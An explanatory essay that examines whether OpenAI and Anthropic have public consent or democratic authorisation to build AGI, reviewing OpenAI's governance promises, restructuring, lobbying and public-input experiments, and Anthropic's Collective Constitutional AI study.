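# Whether AI Companies Have Public Consent to Build AGI

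## What consent would mean, and what OpenAI has promised

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the stated goal of several AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined it in 2023 as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Its Charter, an earlier statement of principles, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The people building these systems expect great wealth from them and also fear disaster. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the people who would live with either result have had no part in the effort to build them, which raises the question of whether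 the companies have their consent, or need it.

Arguments about public consent often confuse the decision to build AGI with decisions about model behaviour. The decision to build covers whether anyone should develop AGI, who should do it, and when. Model behaviour is how a released system responds to its users, including which requests it refuses. People can have a say in what a system refuses without having any say in whether AGI is built.

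The public's say over what a company does can also be weak or strong. A company that gathers public input remains free to set it aside. Public consent requires that the people affected agree, with adequate information and a real power to refuse. Democratic authorisation is permission given through elections, laws or another process that binds the company, and it does not need everyone's agreement. For example, a legislature can license a nuclear plant over the neighbours' objections, and the neighbours can then vote the legislature out. Authorisation is the more attainable standard for AGI, because no project on that scale could get all eight billion people to agree. People who demand "consent" to AGI often seem to mean something close to authorisation. Under either standard, the public must be able to change what the company does by refusing.

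### The elected board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its first promise on public consent went further than any later one. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that the organisation was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason, which Gary Marcus reprints in *Sam Altman, then and now*, was that an outsider to the project would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

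Altman did not specify what the board would govern. Louise Liebeskind's essay in the technology journal The New Atlantis, *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, treats it as a board for AI in general. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, took it to mean the company's board. On Thompson's reading, the idea was radical because directors elected by the world could have told OpenAI to stop.

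Thompson read the remark back to Altman at a United Nations event in Geneva in May 2024. According to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman answered that "something like that" would still be good to do. When Thompson asked for a little more, Altman said, "I will pass." The historian Jill Lepore writes in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives* that no such board was ever created.

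### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

By February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI had stopped mentioning elections. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that it wanted access to AGI, its benefits and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". It said that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity", and called for "public consultation for major decisions".

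Consultation gives the public less power than an election, because whoever consults the public still makes the decision. OpenAI did not say which decisions count as major, who would run the consultation, or what would happen if the public said no.

OpenAI answered the largest question, whether to build AGI, before inviting the public to help govern it. It wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", and that society and the developers would instead have to work out how to get it right. The company hoped for a "global conversation" on three questions: how to govern these systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly and how to share access fairly. It did not include the question of whether to build them.

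OpenAI's remark about stopping combines two claims, that a permanent stop would be undesirable and that it would be impossible. A large upside supports the first claim, at least for people who share OpenAI's estimate of the upside and will accept the risk, but it gives no reason to believe the second. The second claim matters more to the question of consent, since there would be little point in asking the public to refuse something that nobody could prevent.

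OpenAI's position was more flexible than its critics sometimes allow. It ruled out stopping *forever*, which leaves room for a pause. It also conceded that progress "could hit a wall", so it treated AGI as a settled aim but not a certain outcome. It wrote that independent review might become important before future systems are trained, that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and that public standards should cover when to stop a training run. But all these measures govern the pace or manner of a project that goes ahead.

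OpenAI's main defence of this order of events is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt and respond. The argument has some force, because people can hardly give informed agreement to a technology that none of them has used. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition lets people work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Liebeskind partly agrees in The New Atlantis, observing that people deliberate badly about problems they have not yet seen. But she also asks what happens if many people do not want to live in the world Altman describes, and she expects companies to entrench AI in the economy little by little in the meantime.

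Her worry seems right as far as consent goes. Using ChatGPT teaches people more about ChatGPT than about a system smarter than they are, and each release that businesses and schools come to depend on makes the next one harder to refuse. Iterative deployment could still support consent if the public could decline the next step at certain points. OpenAI reserved that decision for itself, writing that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

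The same post listed safeguards inside the company. OpenAI capped the returns its shareholders could earn, so it would have less reason to risk deploying something catastrophic. A nonprofit governed the business and could override for-profit interests. OpenAI also said it was important for efforts like its own to undergo independent audits before releasing new systems, and it promised more detail about this later that year.

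### Who should set the limits

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that the upsides are tremendous, the cost of building it falls each year, and the number of builders is rising rapidly. They said that stopping all of them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

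Their own proposals are in tension with this. The three wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit every project above a certain capability or computing threshold and to restrict how developers deploy the results. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable. An authority that can find and restrict every large project already has much of what it would need to forbid one. OpenAI could reply that falling costs will eventually bring superintelligence within reach of projects too small to track, so a permanent ban would need ever more intrusive monitoring. That argument works against a permanent ban but is much weaker against a halt of some years, which is closer to what many pause advocates want. They ask for frontier development to stop or slow until stated conditions are met.

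The three founders went further on democracy than the February post, writing that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI ...". Bounds and defaults concern model behaviour, meaning what a system may do at all and what it does unless a user changes the settings. The founders admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for such decisions and planned to experiment, which led to a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. For the most powerful systems, they asked for "strong public oversight" of governance and deployment. The founders themselves answered the question of why OpenAI was building the technology at all, rather than putting it to the public.

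Altman took the same position in interviews that year. In March 2023, Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News asked him who should define the guardrails. "Society should," he replied, according to BYU's *AI Transcript (Condensed)*. He imagined major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document on what AI systems should do, should not do and should never touch, which developers would then follow. Such a document could amount to democratic authorisation, but only of how models behave. In the meantime, a team at OpenAI was deciding what ChatGPT could share with its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). Jarvis also asked whether Altman would push a button to stop the technology if it carried a 5% chance of ending the world. "I would push a button to slow it down," he said.

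That June, at a Bloomberg conference, an interviewer asked Altman why the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said, adding that nobody should trust one company either, and that "The board can fire me", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. In a longer version quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*, he also said the board should over time be democratised to include all of humanity, which repeated the 2016 idea, still without a date or method.

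But Altman also said that month that he did not want to take OpenAI public soon, because "we're likely to make some decisions that public market investors would view very strangely" once the company developed superintelligence (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). He expected OpenAI's leaders to make those decisions, although their independence from shareholders may well be good for safety.

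### The plans of 2026

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) put "democratization" first among five principles. He wrote that key decisions about AI should come through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just made by AI labs". This wording leaves the labs some say in those decisions without specifying how much. Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change.

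Much of the document, however, uses democracy to mean access. Altman argued that either a handful of companies can hold power or people can hold it in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI pursues the second by putting general AI in as many hands as possible. A year earlier, in a letter to employees included in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (Taylor and Altman, 2025), he had used "democratic AI" to mean powerful tools for everyone and wide freedom in using them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that on this logic OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. The objection is a good one, because people can have full use of a technology without any say in whether it is built.

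The June plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), is more specific about what OpenAI intends to build. Its three goals are an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They argued for the automated researcher partly on the grounds that safety work needs it and partly on the grounds that it would help reach a world after AGI in which "we collectively decide the path toward the future". Under this plan, the collective decision would come after the system is built, or at best while it is being built.

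Altman and Pachocki also asked for an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This is among the closest things to a public power of refusal that OpenAI proposed in these years, though governments would hold that power and the organisation does not exist. They did not make their own goals conditional on its creation.

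Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI, has since given a reason to care about that order. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on the company's site but expressing only his own views, he argues that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that advanced AI may end that dependence. People could then lose their influence even if they kept their votes. Ball is writing about the balance of power in society at large and does not apply the point to OpenAI's own plans. But if he is right, people have more leverage before AGI than after it, and a consultation held afterwards would be worth less.

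### Promises and record

Events in November 2023 tested Altman's assurance that the board could fire him. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that OpenAI's directors had a duty to represent the interests of "humanity". The board then had six members, three co-founders and three independent directors, and four of them dismissed Altman on 17 November. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. "The board did have all of the power there," Altman said afterwards, in remarks that Fortune (2024) reported. The board did have the formal power, but employees and investors settled the outcome, and the people whose interests the directors had a duty to represent could neither choose them nor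 keep them in office.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The nonprofit would have had no special control over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, extracted 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the plan. Under the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors own the rest. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model for safety reasons.

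That is real power, and Not For Private Gain counts it as a great improvement on the original proposal. But the group also notes that OpenAI no longer reserves AGI itself for the nonprofit to govern, as it once did. Other shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. The overlap between the two boards weakens the arrangement further. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The newer of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bank chiefs had joined in July, as OpenAI considered a stock market listing in 2027.

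The restructuring is the closest thing to democratic authorisation in this history. Two elected officials with legal power over OpenAI made it change a plan it had already announced. They used charity law and set conditions about control, safety and money, but neither ruled on whether OpenAI may build AGI.

OpenAI has moved towards its 2023 promise on outside audits. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in 2026 under which six companies agreed to work with "independent auditors". In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its work from inside. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and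 request delays. Such assessors can supply the information the public needs in order to consent, but they cannot consent on its behalf.

| Promise | Record by December 2026 | Main source for the record |
|---|---|---|
| A board elected by "wide swaths of the world" (2016) | Never created; directors arrive by appointment | Lepore; OpenAI Foundation |
| Public consultation for major decisions (2023) | Experiments on model behaviour; talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general about the restructuring; the 2026 plan sets out its AGI goals without mentioning a consultation on them | Taylor and Altman; Altman and Pachocki |
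| Nonprofit control that can override for-profit interests (2023) | Kept for appointing directors and for safety decisions; otherwise reduced | Not For Private Gain |
| A cap on shareholders' returns (2023) | Abandoned; all holders now have ordinary stock | OpenAI |
| Independent audits before release (2023) | Partly met, through a voluntary pledge and four embedded assessors | Rozen |

When OpenAI removed its profit cap, Altman wrote in Taylor and Altman that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world of many. That may be sound business reasoning, but it also means that when its own circumstances changed, OpenAI removed a safeguard it had offered to the public. It could do so because a promise of this kind is not binding.

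### OpenAI and the legislatures

Laws are binding, but critics say OpenAI resists them. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* responded that OpenAI has resisted lawmakers' attempts at regulation "at every turn". (The columnist discloses being engaged to someone who works at Anthropic.) The column gives four examples. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor then vetoed. It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act. It backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. It also sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena at the home of a nonprofit advocate for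 SB 53, California's transparency bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing such nonprofits.

Companies routinely argue against bills, and the column concedes that this is "to some extent" working within the democratic process. The subpoena is more troubling because, even if its purpose was to learn about Musk, it put legal pressure on a private advocate for a law that would apply to OpenAI.

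OpenAI responds that it wants a different kind of regulation. Fast Company Middle East quotes Altman telling the Bloomberg audience in 2023 that developers above a very high capability threshold should need certification, external audits and safety tests, while small startups and open-source projects should be exempt from most rules. He said it was intellectually dishonest to accuse OpenAI of trying to capture its regulators. Rozen reports that by autumn 2026 the company's executives were publicly urging federal safety rules.

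Political money complicates that answer. Rozen also reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that is spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes the group as paying to have federal law override state AI laws. The couple's gift was personal and does not prove what OpenAI wants. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million for political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, but that total combines several companies and individuals, including Anthropic, so it does not measure OpenAI's spending.

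"At every turn" is therefore too strong, but a narrower version of the charge holds. OpenAI has asked for oversight by a world body that does not exist and by federal rules that have not been written. But when lawmakers in California and Europe considered specific legislation, OpenAI worked to defeat or weaken it. The 2025 settlement does little to address this. Not For Private Gain notes with regret that the directors' duty to put the mission before shareholders covers safety and security decisions but does not explicitly extend to lobbying.

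## OpenAI's experiments in public input

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders admitted that they did not know how to let the world set the bounds of AI systems. That same month, OpenAI's nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for teams to design a democratic process for this and test it with at least 500 participants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines such a process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by a transparent method.

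Applicants could pick a question from OpenAI's list or write their own. The listed questions included how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes and when, if ever, assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice. The whole list concerned model behaviour because, OpenAI said, it could alter a model as participants recommended and compare the two versions. It acknowledged that democratic processes could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits. Choosing questions this way makes sense for a trial of methods, but it excludes the decision to build AGI, since nobody can try both options and compare the results. OpenAI added that the results were not, "at least for now", meant to bind its decisions, and that the answers mattered less than better ways of reaching them.

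In a separate exercise in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI, asked people what AI companies should prioritise in measuring and reducing risks, with OpenAI as a "committed audience". According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants compared pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public and could add their own concerns. A participant could have written that nobody should build AGI, but the question presupposed that the work would continue.

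### Two ways of finding agreement

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries sought the grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the ten winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The projects OpenAI lists include video discussions with an AI facilitator, a collection of test cases used like legal precedents to judge AI behaviour, and a platform for paying African artists whose work helps train models.

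The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that opposing groups could all accept. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe three trials with the US public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each trial took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and had five steps:

1. Between 250 and 300 people read background material online, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software estimated from each person's few votes how they would have voted on the rest.
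2. The team picked the answers with the highest "bridging" support, meaning the support an answer gets from whichever demographic group likes it least. On this measure, an answer that 60% of every group likes beats one that 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans like. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned the winning answers into draft clauses, and the team chose which to keep.
3. Experts such as doctors and UN staff, whom the team found through personal contacts, suggested corrections.
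4. A second group of 250 to 300 people criticised the draft, and the team revised it.
5. Another 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for the vaccine policy and 81% for the policy on wars. Each policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. OpenAI reported this as over 72% support for "all policy guidelines", which is true of the three complete policies but not of every clause in them. Support for single clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, and a clause calling for regular updates as AI changes averaged 85%.

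One vaccine policy won the support of 72% of each party, which is impressive. But the last group voted on a finished text rather than choosing between rival policies, and support rose after they rated its clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues take the rise as evidence of deliberation, but it could also mean that support depends partly on how the organisers ask. In every session, a small minority thought it wrong to restrict certain answers at all, and the majority outvoted them.

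Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only issues the public can learn about in a short time, and that it does not directly handle cases where no consensus exists but someone must still decide. Both limits probably apply to the question of whether to build AGI.

The second team, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), wanted to represent disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* aims to reduce many written opinions to a short list of statements that represents each body of opinion in proportion to its size. If *n* people share *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people deserves one. The paper's fairness standard, "balanced justified representation", requires assigning everyone to a statement, with about equal numbers for each. No group of at least *n*/*k* people may all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below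 it.

The team used a language model to write new statements and predict how each participant would rate them. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to serve 20 people. The procedure finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest.

Fish and colleagues prove that this meets their standard if the model does both jobs perfectly. Suppose a group of 20 or more people would all rate some statement at least "mostly" right. When the first round that removes one of them begins, the whole group is still present, so their shared statement is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least "mostly". The chosen statement must do at least as well, so at least one member of the group is removed with a statement they rate at least "mostly" right.

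Real models are imperfect, so the team also ran a trial. They surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, used GPT-4 to generate five statements, and showed these to 100 different residents. In the second group, 75% said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18% said "mostly".

Those ratings are high partly because the statements are hard to oppose. Four of the five call for privacy or user control, and the other is that chatbots should not mislead people. The repetition reflects what participants wrote, since 72 of the first 100 had raised privacy or control themselves. But a company that adopted all five statements would still have to decide how much a chatbot should remember when memory makes it more useful. The trial also had fewer participants than the 500 OpenAI had asked for, and they filled in their surveys without discussing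 the subject with one another.

Two of the lessons OpenAI drew from the ten projects bear on consent. Many teams found that public opinion shifted often, even from day to day, so a single survey may soon be out of date. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how the models behaved. Both teams described above recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced their samples by traits such as age and race. That balancing does not correct for enthusiasm about AI, so their results may overstate how content the wider public would be.

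### From the grants to the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, explained its purpose in a talk that April, recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). Lee did not think anyone could trust "any single small group of people" to always choose what is best for the rest of humanity. Lee also presented a definition of AI governance that includes decisions about whether AI should be developed and by whom. The team did narrower work, collecting people's preferences and using them to shape models. Lee gave some commercial reasons for this work, saying that models that suit local values would sell better abroad and that models that behave as people want would give legislators less reason for severe action.

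The team came to focus mainly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The company released a major revision in February 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes.

A larger test followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by the rules in the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the differences were mostly in political content,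 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers, so participants could express preferences only among those answers. If OpenAI measured agreement over pairs of answers, random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

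OpenAI used two methods to look for changes that would close the gaps. In one, a model studied the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. They adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants to check that it had understood their views.

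OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new rule keeps that ban on manipulation and allows content about any politician, party or campaign if it is meant for a broad or unspecified audience. This clarified the policy more than it changed it. OpenAI did not adopt two requests that would have loosened the rules further. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company refused because it risked mass individual targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not object in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first.

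The refusal on political targeting was reasonable, because participants judged answers to single prompts and OpenAI had not asked them to consider what would happen if campaigns generated millions of personalised messages. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) similarly says that people may not fully weigh safety in a brief ranking exercise. But this limitation is also a reason to doubt that such a survey measures informed opinion.

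OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes based on public input when they affected rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Users and developers cannot override the highest-ranking rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec revision of 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on the survey.

OpenAI has continued the research in 2026 but does not appear to have run another survey to revise the Spec. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the 2025 participants' views into written criteria for good answers, such as citing evidence from real trials when a user asks about universal basic income. Then 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, ranked new answers. In paired comparisons, they preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. *CoVal* releases the criteria as data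 for researchers and stresses that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and that "cross-functional stakeholders" approve them. It described collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms that help keep humanity in control of AI. The release notes for the three Spec updates after the September 2025 revision, the latest in August 2026, do not mention a new round of public input.

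### Input without authority

Neither exercise meets OpenAI's own definition of a democratic process. The Collective Dialogues trials came closer, because participants read one another's views and voted on a final policy. But the organisers chose which clauses went into the draft, and OpenAI had no duty to adopt the result. The 2025 survey led to rule changes for a real product, but its participants had less power because they ranked answers without deliberating together and never voted on the changes. OpenAI published its methods and data, which made much of the process transparent, but its staff decided the outcome in private.

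The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, calls participation in OpenAI's grant programme "purely advisory", since power stays with the company, and says the work looks like market research presented as a public good. It also objects that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models, and that they took AI's place in society for granted. Its essay draws on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that more participation is the right remedy and would rather make government agencies more democratic.

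The criticism that these exercises were market research is partly fair. Lee's talk listed commercial benefits, and a survey of which answers people prefer is useful to any company selling a chatbot. But OpenAI turned down two popular requests in 2025, citing public harm for one of them, and it published data that competitors can use. The criticism that participants lacked authority is stronger, because OpenAI could ignore all of them in both exercises without breaking a rule or a promise.

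OpenAI anticipated this objection when it launched the grants. It wrote that truly democratic processes are "a high bar to meet", and described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation and as steps toward something more ambitious. This is a fair defence of a first experiment. Binding the company to untested methods would also have been unwise, especially when opinions changed from day to day.

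The defence has become weaker with time. In 2025 OpenAI still called its survey a first iteration and an early-stage experiment, and it has set no date for letting participants decide anything. Public input can complement regulation only where regulation exists, and OpenAI has lobbied against or tried to weaken several specific proposed laws. The 2023 post also described the grants as a step towards democratic oversight of AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Since then the company has asked the public about medical advice, privacy, political content and erotica, but not about whether or when to build AGI or superintelligence.

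## Anthropic's publicly written constitution and what followed

In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked people to rank answers that it had supplied. Two years earlier, Anthropic had let members of the public write rules for a chatbot and had then trained a model on them. This was possible because Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, relies on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and many thousands of these choices teach the chatbot which kind of reply to give. Rewriting the principles can therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

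Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To find out what outsiders would write instead, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, the group behind the 2023 exercise on AI risks. In a blog post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic admitted that developers play an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values.

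### Recruiting and voting

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the company's tools did not cover it. Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In a pilot without this screen, participants submitted confused and off-topic text.

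The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than both reading and talking about AI. The screen probably excluded many people who will live with AI but don't follow news about it, and any claim of public consent would have to cover them too.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. They did not discuss the statements with one another.

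The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, and it reworded some of the rest. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original total.

### Group-aware consensus

The researchers wanted principles that different kinds of people could accept, so they did not simply count votes. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they voted, and here it found two. For each statement, the researchers then calculated its *group-aware consensus*, which is the product of each group's estimated probability of agreeing:

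GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90% of one group and 81% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the figures are 95% and 50%, the score is 0.475. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement passes and the second fails. The second would fail even if the first group had 900 members and the other had 100, although about 90% of all participants would then agree with it. This protects small groups from being overruled, but it also excludes some very popular ideas. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to pass.

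Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements. They explained that training was more likely to work if the new constitution resembled the old one in length and density. They then merged similar statements and rephrased each as an instruction to the grader, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." This left 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58.

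Each of these steps involved judgement. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion, and that it was not sure removing them was right.

The researchers also wrote 21 "seed" statements as examples for participants. They thought these were unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see them. The voting data they released gives some reason to doubt this. Three seed statements, on marginalised communities, historical injustice and the common good, each drew more than 900 votes, while many of the participants' own statements drew fewer than 200. None of the three came close to the cut-off, but votes on them helped to define the two opinion groups on which every score depended.

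Participants agreed on a lot, partly because the method did not require them to choose between competing values. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and respectful. Participants also voted on a statement that AI should put the common good first and another that it should put individual liberty first, and neither passed. The final constitution favours replies that follow the conversation "without filter" and also forbids replies that help with unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

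### What happened to objections

None of the statements in the paper's appendices opposes developing AI, but this is only weak evidence that participants had no objection. Participants were asked for rules for a chatbot that Anthropic was already building, and moderators could have removed a statement such as "do not build this" as irrelevant. They did remove a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, which concerned who may use AI rather than what it should say.

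Some participants did ask for AI to be kept under control. The scores below come from the votes that the researchers released.

| Statement | Agreement in the two groups | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI should never control humans" | 93% and 96% | 0.89 | Merged into a principle |
| "AI should be watched but be useful to everyone" | 90% and 87% | 0.78 | Above the cut-off, but no matching principle |
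| "AI should be controlled and have limits" | 81% and 89% | 0.72 | Just below the cut-off |
| "The AI should act in support of democracy" | 67% and 65% | 0.44 | Well below the cut-off |

The second statement had enough support, yet none of the 75 principles mentions watching AI. This is probably because the researchers kept only statements they could turn into training principles, and watching a chatbot is a job for its developer or a government, not something the chatbot can be trained to do. The first statement, a demand about AI's place in the world, survived because it could become a rule that a grader can use to choose between two replies: "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans."

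Group-aware consensus would also be a poor way to decide whether to build AGI. If the public were split, both "build it" and "do not build it" would fall below the cut-off, and the company would carry on as before. Huang and colleagues did not intend it for that purpose. They wrote that they had not addressed public input into governance decisions and warned that their work could do harm by distracting from such input.

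### The public's model

To see what difference the public's rules made, Anthropic trained two otherwise identical small models, one with a constitution of the public's principles and one with Anthropic's own. Both models are long superseded, so their scores matter only as a 2023 comparison between the two.

The two documents shared roughly half their concepts. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which prints both, notes that the public emphasised objectivity and accessibility more and described good behaviour more often than bad. The models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (85.6% and 85.2%).

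The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the information given can't settle a question. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with an especially large improvement on disability. It also answered some questions that Anthropic's model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's declined to take a view.

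The harmlessness results are less clear. Human raters compared the models in conversation, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Anthropic's model scored 22 and the public's model scored 0. Huang and colleagues label this measure "harmfulness" in their table, which would make Anthropic's model worse, but call it harmlessness in the text, which would make it better. They then conclude that people found Anthropic's model slightly more *helpful*. The blog post had reported no significant difference. The gap is small whichever label is right, since 22 Elo points correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons.

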